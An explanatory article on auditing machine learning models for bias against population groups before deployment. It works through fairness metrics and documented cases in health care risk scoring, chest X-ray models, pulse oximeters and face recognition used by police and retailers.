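# Detecting bias against population groups before a machine learning model is deployed, and what transparency adds

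## What a bias audit measures, and two kinds of transparency

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person from recorded information. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to get worse, banks to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay, and employers to sort job applications. Developers usually build a modern model by giving a learning program many past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing the rules by hand. The program searches for features associated with the recorded outcome, which is called the label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter. People label old messages as spam or not spam, and the program finds the phrases and sender addresses that tend to go with each label.

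A machine learning model can perform well on average and badly for some of the people who depend on it. A bias audit is a structured check of whether a model's errors or decisions differ between population groups in a way that harms someone. A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as race, sex, age, skin tone or income, or a combination of these. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness measures in the literature on clinical models, only 19 of which were designed for health care. The common measures use simple arithmetic.

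### From a score to a decision

A hospital model for detecting a dangerous condition might use a patient's age, blood pressure and main complaint on arrival. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, which staff read as the probability that the patient has the condition. Staff need a rule for acting on the score, so someone picks a threshold, say 0.4, and the software flags every patient who scores at or above it. Flagged patients get a scan, while the others wait. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms, even though the model hasn't changed, which is why Matos and colleagues object to thresholds that have no clinical rationale.

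Now suppose the hospital runs the model on 1,200 patients from each of two groups and later learns who really had the condition.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| True cases (base rate) | 360 (30%) | 120 (10%) |
| Flagged patients | 420 | 140 |
| Flagged patients who are true cases | 252 | 84 |
| Flagged patients without the condition | 168 | 56 |
| Sensitivity: share of true cases that the model catches | 252 / 360 = 70% | 84 / 120 = 70% |
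| False positive rate: share of people without the condition whom the model flags | 168 / 840 = 20% | 56 / 1,080 = 5.2% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who are true cases | 252 / 420 = 60% | 84 / 140 = 60% |
| Selection rate: share of all patients whom the model flags | 420 / 1,200 = 35% | 140 / 1,200 = 11.7% |

Let Y = 1 mean that a patient has the condition, and let A be the group, S the score and t the threshold. Sensitivity for group a is P(S ≥ t | Y = 1, A = a), roughly the notation used in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026). The false positive rate replaces Y = 1 with Y = 0, and the selection rate omits Y. Precision swaps Y = 1 and S ≥ t, giving P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, A = a).

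Two of these measures are the same for both groups. In each group, a sick patient has a 70% chance of being flagged, and a flag is correct 60% of the time. But a healthy patient in group A is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group B. This matters more if a flag leads to a biopsy than if it leads to a blood test. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that equal sensitivity does not guarantee an equal burden of false positives, and that when base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalize all such measures at once.

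The selection rate is the only one of these measures that an auditor can compute without knowing who was ill. Matos and colleagues think measures of that type are more appropriate where the labels may reflect past inequities. But a gap in selection rates is weak evidence of bias by itself, because even a model that never made a mistake would flag 30% of group A and 10% of group B.

Pooling the groups hides most of this. The false positive rate for all 2,400 patients is 11.7%, which doesn't match the rate in either group. Sensitivity is 70% in both groups, but the estimate is less precise for group B because it has fewer true cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 75% for group A, with 360 true cases, and from about 62% to 78% for group B, with 120. Matos and colleagues found that fairness measures are rarely reported with such intervals.

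Calibration is a property of the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. It means that predicted risk agrees with observed frequency: as *Beyond Mallampati* puts it for models of difficult airways, a predicted 20% should correspond to an observed 20%. A bias audit checks this within each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a.

If the equation fails for one group, people with the same score face different true risks, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that decisions based on the score are then less justified for one group than for the other. The table records only who got a flag, so it can't show whether the example model is calibrated, but it does allow a partial check. Among patients without a flag, 108 of 780 in group A (13.8%) and 36 of 1,060 in group B (3.4%) had the condition. *Fairness vs Performance*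 (2026) calls this share the false omission rate. If the model is calibrated, its scores for those patients must average 13.8% in group A and 3.4% in group B. Suppose they averaged 7.8% in both groups. The pooled average would match the observed frequency (144 of 1,840), but the model would understate the risk in group A by six percentage points and overstate it in group B by more than four.

### Where bias enters

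Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks because the detector had lacked examples. A colleague whose hiring model rates few women as suitable also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human assessors' ratings and the new ratings carry the same prejudice. An auditor who finds a gap still has to find out where it came from, because similar gaps can need different remedies.

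Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine. For most purposes, looking in four places is enough.

Bias can come from who is in the data. Records from a smartphone app under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Suresh and Guttag point out that even perfectly representative sampling does not fully solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population still supplies few examples.

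Another source of bias is a label that doesn't match what the developer wants to predict. A developer who wants to predict pain may have only records of the painkillers doctors prescribed. If doctors under-treated a group, the model can then underestimate that group's pain. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program from its past admissions decisions, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and applicants with an immigrant background. Audits can miss this kind of bias because sensitivity, false positive rate, precision and calibration all treat the label as the truth, so a model can score equally well for every group while predicting the wrong thing.

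Models can also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. An X-ray model might rely on signs that an image came from a portable scanner, which one hospital uses for its sickest patients, and then lose accuracy at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone. Developers don't choose these features. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Unberath, a specialist in AI-assisted medicine, says of developers that "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

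Finally, bias can enter through how people use the output. *ECHO* (2025) describes tools that developers built to inform decisions but that end up determining them. A clerk who should weigh the software's rejection against the rest of the file may treat it as final, and testing the model alone will not reveal that.

### Treatment and performance

"Bias" can refer to two different problems, which audits need different tests to detect. Differential treatment means that the attribute itself changes the output, as when a model gives different scores to two patients who differ only in race. Differential performance means that the model makes more errors for one group, which can happen even if the attribute is not an input. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) prefers the phrase "group-wise model performance disparities" for differential performance because "biased" has too many meanings.

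In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict at triage whether the hospital would admit a patient. Even without race as an input, the model showed differential performance. It identified 64.7% of the White patients whom the hospital went on to admit, 53.5% of the Black patients and 48.9% of the Hispanic patients.

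The researchers then trained a version with race as an input. Across 50 repeated runs, predicted admission probabilities rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients and fell by 3.1 for Black and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. Sensitivity dropped to 43.2% for Black and 38.9% for Hispanic patients and rose slightly to 65.4% for White patients. Overall accuracy was 76.75% for both versions, so comparing them on that figure alone would have missed these differences. As a control, the researchers equalised the group sizes and shuffled the race entries among patients. The average shift then fell below one percentage point in every group, which is good evidence that the race input caused the original shifts.

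These numbers need careful interpretation. The label is a past admission decision, so low sensitivity for Black patients means that the model often failed to predict what the hospital did, and is weaker evidence about who needed a bed. The hospital also admitted 43% of White patients in the data, compared with 29% of Black and 25% of Hispanic patients. A group with a lower base rate tends to have a smaller share of its members above a common threshold even if the scores are well calibrated, as they mostly were here. The comparison is also between two separately trained models. A paired-version test checks for differential treatment more directly by running the same case twice through one model and changing only the group attribute.

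US law makes a similar distinction, which *What's in a Name?* (2024) summarises. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a policy that does not mention the characteristic and lacks a sound justification. These terms match the statistical ones only loosely, because a model can treat groups differently without anyone intending it. *What's in a Name?* also shows that the classification depends on which detail an auditor changes. It varies the names in questions to a language model, and it classes any difference in the answers as possible disparate impact because a name correlates with race but is not itself race.

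### What "before deployment" covers

The developer tests the model first, normally on data held back from training. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* includes such an audit of a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive-care patients. On 9,806 held-back cases, the model was worst at ranking patients by risk among those aged 80 and over, who also died most often. The audit found calibration gaps of 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race, and it marked both groups for recalibration before deployment. Some of its five warnings could be due to chance, because it covered many subgroups and did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

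For medical devices, a regulator may then review the developer's evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance on AI-enabled devices mentions sensitivity, predictive values (which include precision) and subgroup analysis, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The draft text, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, also mentions collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. The FDA has placed the final version on the "B-list" of a guidance agenda, so these were still proposals at that point. Authorisation also shows less than many buyers assume. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 authorised devices, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death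 or readmission.

The buyer makes the last check, because its patients may not resemble the developer's. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a staged procedure that suits this check, using a model of prolonged opioid use as the test case. The procedure measures the model's performance on the original data, applies the unchanged model to an outside database, and then retrains it on the outside data. A drop between the original and outside results means the model does not generalize well. Comparing the outside results with the retrained model's helps show whether differences between the two datasets caused the drop.

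Some hospitals do not want this job. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes provider groups lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the performance of these devices, on the grounds that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The companies may have the most expertise, but they cannot run the local test without the hospital's records.

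### Transparency of the model and about the model

An auditor can do everything described so far without seeing inside the model, by feeding in cases and counting errors. Two kinds of transparency let people find out more. Transparency *of* the model means being able to see what it relies on to produce an output. Transparency *about* the model means disclosure of its data, purpose, test results and limits, often in a model card, a short standard document that includes results by group.

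Official documents tend to use "transparency" for both kinds. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), which the British medicines regulator issued jointly with the FDA and Health Canada, defines transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". Logic here means how the device reached a result, and "when available" applies only to it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds more clearly. It places interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, at the level of the model, and treats disclosure about the inputs and decisions before training, and about effects on society afterwards, as separate matters.

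In the Boston experiment, Licoppe and colleagues also applied SHAP, a technique that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. The patient's main complaint contributed by far the most, and race contributed only modestly. Sensitivity for Black patients had fallen by ten percentage points when race was added, but a reader who saw only the SHAP chart might conclude that adding race was harmless. The results by group show this fall but not that the main complaint drives most predictions. Similarly, a model card could include the whole table for groups A and B without explaining what produced the scores.

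People who want to prevent harm from biased models disagree about which tools to rely on. Some favour testing a model's results for each group, some favour examining its inner workings, and some favour publishing how developers tested it. Others think none of these protects people on its own.

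## Harm on record in health care and safety systems

People who disagree about how to protect the public from biased models mostly argue from the same few cases, and the evidence in those cases is uneven. Researchers have often run a model on many people and found that it made more mistakes for one group. They have documented few injuries, meaning cases in which an identifiable person lost treatment, money or liberty because of a model's output. A large error gap in a test does not establish how many people were hurt.

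### A health model that predicted cost instead of need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk models to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, models of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year. Outsiders can rarely examine these models. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, however, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one model's inputs, its scores, the label its developer had chosen and the patients' later medical records.

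The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. In effect, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, even though race was not an input.

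The cause was the label the developer had trained the model to predict. The model was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was total medical spending in the coming year. Spending is easy to read from insurance claims and rises with illness, but it also depends on whether people get care when they are ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, demands from jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of spending understated how much care Black patients needed.

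A routine bias audit would probably have passed this model. At the median score, later health care costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated for both groups, as long as the auditor accepted cost as the thing to predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point about validity checks in general, arguing that under a conventional check, cost would have counted as a reliable, well-measured quantity and the model would have been cleared.

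The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those automatically selected, comes from a simulation of correcting the disparity. The researchers took the White patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation relies on patients' actual health during the year, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction, so the figure is not an estimate of what a better label would achieve.

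To see what a better label could do, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
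| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the forecast of spending less accurate, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money but matters less to a programme for sick people. The baseline here is 14.1% instead of 17.7% because the researchers built their own cost model from this hospital's patients.

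Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, it would have been 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its own national data and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include this fix in a later version of the product.

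The manufacturer's own rerun suggests that a check before release could have found the problem, because the company did the comparison with data it held. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* shows that such a check can be small. Its method, AEquity, compares candidate labels to find the one that disadvantages a group least. It needed 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. But its developers already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues that cost was the likely source of the bias. An auditor working before 2019 would have had to think of checking the scores against illness as well as against the label.

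The evidence that help was misallocated in this case is strong, but the evidence that patients were injured as a result is weaker. Obermeyer and colleagues cite medical studies implying that the differences in blood pressure and diabetes correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Those figures describe how much sicker Black patients were at the same score, not how many people died or got worse because the model didn't select them for help.

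### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Hospitals could use image models to sort X-rays so that radiologists see the most urgent ones first. A sick patient whom the model marks as healthy would then go to the back of the queue. To study this error, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. The models could label an image with various diseases or with "no finding", meaning no visible disease. The underdiagnosis rate (100% minus the sensitivity) is the share of patients with a disease to whom the model gives "no finding".

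In the largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had higher rates in a second collection and in all three combined.

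The third collection showed the opposite, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give two reasons to put little weight on this result: the estimate for the oldest patients used only 37 test images, and the hospital involved admits only people with illnesses that its doctors are studying.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The models therefore tended to label these patients healthy. If they had simply been worse at reading these patients' X-rays, both kinds of error should have been more common. For age, some of that tendency could come from base rates, as in the Boston admissions data, because far fewer of the patients under 20 were ill. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often a "no finding" result was wrong, the gaps tended to reverse, favouring women over men and younger patients over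 older ones. Underdiagnosis is still a reasonable main measure, because in a queue the dangerous error is labelling a sick person healthy.

Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The radiologists may also have missed more disease in some groups. A model that repeats their mistakes is scored as correct, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one.

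The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested for it in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can apply to many tasks. This one handles both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the researchers again found substantial gaps between patient groups, especially by age. Among women, underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20% between those over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. As in the 2021 research, groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms.

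Both studies are, in effect, checks that any developer could run before release with held-back images and information about the patients. Two of the three collections from 2021 record only age and sex, so a developer who relied on those two could not have tested for bias by race or insurance. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues built their models for the study, so no patient went without treatment because of diagnoses the models missed, but products that work the same way could cause that harm.

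### Pulse oximeters

Medical devices had this problem before machine learning. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger and measuring how much the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment absorbs light too, so the device can overstate the oxygen level of people with darker skin. A patient who needs oxygen may then have a reading that looks safe. Checking for this bias is simple in principle. Testers compare the device's readings with blood measurements from volunteers with a wide range of skin tones, and they do not need access to the device's software.

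Even so, US rules were unfinished in late 2026. The FDA published its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 1 October, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that final guidance on pulse oximeters was in the second tier, to be published if resources permit. The plan lists final guidance on AI-enabled devices among the top priorities, up from the B-list in an earlier agenda. The oximeter is a useful precedent because regulators have been slow to settle what manufacturers must show, even though its fault has a known physical cause and an obvious test. Most machine learning models are harder to test.

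### Error gaps in face recognition

Public debate about bias in face recognition often starts with Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found that they did worst on darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that people widely cite such results against recognition programs that nobody had tested. Their own study, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to provide the missing tests.

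A face recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and reports a match if their similarity score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. The consequences of these errors depend on how the program is used. A false negative on a phone makes the owner try again, whereas a false positive in a search for a suspect can lead to an accusation.

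Grother and colleagues ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from US government sources such as mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of 3. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality photos from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men, and for the oldest and youngest people than for middle-aged adults.

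These gaps are avoidable. A number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photos are at least part of the cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute's running summary of such tests, also gives under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of false positives. It attributes false negatives largely to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera not adjusted for a very tall traveller. Some developers also did much better than others. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports NIST's summary of searches through an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. False positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

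The NIST study criticizes how many academic studies report their results. These studies fix the false positive rate and then compare false negatives, but operators almost always use a single threshold for everyone. The academic method therefore hides the differences in false positives that people would face in practice.

Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. It also concludes that differences between groups persist, and that they are harder to measure and may be larger outside controlled settings.

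In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tested eight face recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic examiners use. He generated images of 4,991 fictional people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, as passport photos, everyday scenes, CCTV stills and video. The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false positive rate, while European faces had almost no false positives. The newest system had the best results on CCTV stills but the widest gaps between groups on video.

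Such gaps can distort evidence in court. Forensic examiners increasingly report a match as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 should mean that the similarity score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. When Geradts converted scores to ratios with one formula for everyone, the evidence came out too strong for Indonesian faces and too weak for Northern European faces, with about a fivefold difference between these extremes.

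The main weakness of this study is its use of artificial faces, because the image generator can make members of some groups look too alike. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates from one generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones, and the measured effect was roughly half as large with a second generator. He therefore repeated the test on two collections of real photos with known identities. White faces again had by far the lowest false positive rate, at 0.13 to 0.17 times the average. In the collection with better images, the rate for the worst-affected group was still 6 to 19 times that of the least-affected group, depending on the system. This gives reason to doubt that good photos solve the problem, although the result on artificial passport pictures was reassuring. The direction of the bias looks secure, but its size is still uncertain.

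### Face search in UK policing

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) for the Home Office, evaluated software that UK police were already using, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Officers with a photo of an unknown suspect can use it to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos.

NPL photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photos. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches, and the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, so by that measure alone it was close to perfect for every group.

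The other 3,914 searches were for volunteers who were not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table shows the percentage of these searches that produced at least one false positive and the percentage of true matches the program found at each threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
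| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. Nearly all of the false positives for Black people came from searches for women. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program found 98% of true matches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. An honest tester who reported only one threshold could therefore make the same software look either fair or badly biased.

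A false positive affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search photo. The two people usually belong to the same group, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. NPL calculated what would happen if search photos followed the pattern of arrests, using figures in which Black women account for about 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the people whom the program wrongly ranked first, and White men 29%.

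A check before release could have found all this. The Metropolitan Police had collected the test photos in 2022 to evaluate another company's software, and NIST had shown in 2019 how common such gaps were. The police database also used old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives the current version as 5.9 and quotes Cognitec as saying that upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced bias.

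Some officials knew about the problem well before the public did. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, documents show that they had known for over a year. Police forces had successfully opposed a measure that reduced the bias, complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, its deputy commissioner said that the office had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. More testing would not have solved this problem, because the bias was already known and the failure was in not acting on it.

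The Home Office replied that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Whether a test finds statistically significant bias depends on the threshold and the size of the test. In NPL's results for the old software at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and White people had none, but NPL considered the differences at that setting too small to assess as significant. A test with a few hundred volunteers can easily miss a real gap in a rare error.

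The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The gap in the British case is unusually well measured, but Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the commissioners knew of no one whom the technology had harmed, which they said was "more by luck than design".

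### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Most of the documented harm occurred in the US. FAS counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face recognition matches by March 2026, and most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit and needed two years to clear his name. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. Another victim, a White grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home after police accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

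The injuries are not in dispute, but it is less certain how far differences in error rates between groups caused them. The photo that led police to Gatlin was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, which no program could be expected to match reliably. Police arrested him without corroborating evidence. In other cases, officers' suggestive remarks prompted witnesses to confirm the software's candidate. Testing the software on good photos and reporting results by group would not have revealed any of these problems, but a test on pictures as poor as the one in Gatlin's case might have shown that nobody should rely on the software for such images, whatever the suspect's race.

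Police forces often answer that an officer reviews every match, but Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people do this poorly, and that the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photo affect the result. They also point out that in many investigations the program returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search, so the result depends on the reviewer and not on differences in the program's false positive rates. FAS adds that programs now often outperform people at comparing faces and tend to fail on the hardest pairs, which human reviewers are also least likely to get right.

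Nine cases are also too few to calculate a rate of wrongful arrest for each group. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests through face recognition in their first five years of using it. To compare groups, a researcher would need to know how many searches police ran for each group and how many of the resulting arrests were mistaken. Some people may never have learned that software had picked them out, so the number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than nine.

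Face recognition can harm people even when it doesn't lead to an arrest. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it in stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in non-White neighbourhoods, used low-quality photos and trained its employees poorly. Federal regulators found more false matches in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, criticised the safeguards the company had put in place before deployment and banned it from using face recognition in its stores for five years. A trial in a few stores that counted false matches by neighbourhood could have revealed the problem before the company installed the system widely.

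## The case for testing results group by group

Biased models hurt people through their outputs rather than directly through their code. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied offered help according to a score, and Rite Aid's staff searched customers because of false matches. Supporters of group-by-group testing conclude that an auditor should compare a model's outputs with what turned out to be true, separately for each group.

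For such a test, an auditor needs only each person's group, the model's output and the actual outcome. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an auditor who sees only people's protected attributes (such as race and sex), their true labels and the decisions about them, and who may not know what other data the model uses. A company can therefore keep its model secret and still let outsiders test it.

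The test also yields numbers that a regulator can check. If a developer reports a sensitivity of 88% for Black women, anyone with the same cases and outputs can recompute it. Results by group can also reveal harm that looks small when inspecting the model's internals, as they did in the Boston admissions experiment.

All of this depends on a well-designed test, and most of the design work comes before anyone computes an error rate.

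### Naming the harm and choosing the groups

An auditor starts by asking who will act on the score, what they will do, and what will happen to the patient if the score is wrong. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) answers these questions for three kinds of hospital model and arrives at a different measure for each.

| The model predicts | What staff do with the score | The error to worry about most | What to compare between groups |
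|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Arrange home visits and follow-up | A high-risk patient goes home without support | Sensitivity |
| Sepsis | Order tests and start antibiotics | Treatment starts hours late | Sensitivity at a fixed rate of alarms |
| Death in hospital | Allocate intensive care, discuss the goals of treatment with families | The stated probability is too high or too low for one group | Calibration, including the worst part of the score range |

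The sepsis row fixes the alarm rate because a model can catch nearly every case by flagging nearly everyone, and nurses then start to ignore the alarms. In the last row, average calibration can hide a large error within one range of scores. When Roy and colleagues tested models on simulated patients, predicted and observed risk differed by about 7 percentage points on average, but by 34 points in the worst of ten score bands. Some of that difference must be noise, since a typical group had only about 300 patients spread over the ten bands. If no single harm dominates, the auditor has to choose between measures that can conflict.

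The result can also depend on which groups are tested. The simulation covered 15 attributes, including insurance, income, housing and language. The largest gaps were by neighbourhood deprivation, income and insurance, while an audit limited to age and sex would have found no significant gap for any of the 16 diseases. The researchers built these patterns into the data, so the ranking is not evidence about real patients, but a real audit with a short list of groups could miss gaps in the same way. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, so auditors should write down the list before they see any results.

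### Checking the data and the label

The records have to be good enough to support the test. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, propose checking for groups that are under-represented, values that are missing more often for some people, features that stand in for a group, implausible records and changes over time. They also set criteria in advance, such as flagging any record with at least a quarter of its fields missing. Their main dataset, 101,766 hospital encounters of patients with diabetes, had no dates, so they reported that they had not checked for changes over time, which is more useful to a reader than leaving the check out.

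Repairing the data doesn't guarantee a fairer model, so an auditor still has to test the results afterward. The researchers reweighted the diabetes records to match a target population and told the model which values were missing. The gap in selection rates between racial groups fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points, but the groups' error rates moved further apart. When they tried the same approach on a set of insurance claims, the gap in selection rates grew slightly.

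The label needs its own check, because the usual measures cannot expose a bad one. AEquity, which used 1,024 patient records to identify cost as a poor label, checks the label before anyone trains the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A small neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the records of one group. The researchers plot its error against the number of records it has trained on, and use the shape of the curve to estimate how many records the group needs. If a label selects similar patients in both groups, the estimates should be close.

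For patients with high total costs, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. For patients with many chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the chronic conditions label, unlike the cost label, selected similar patients in both groups.

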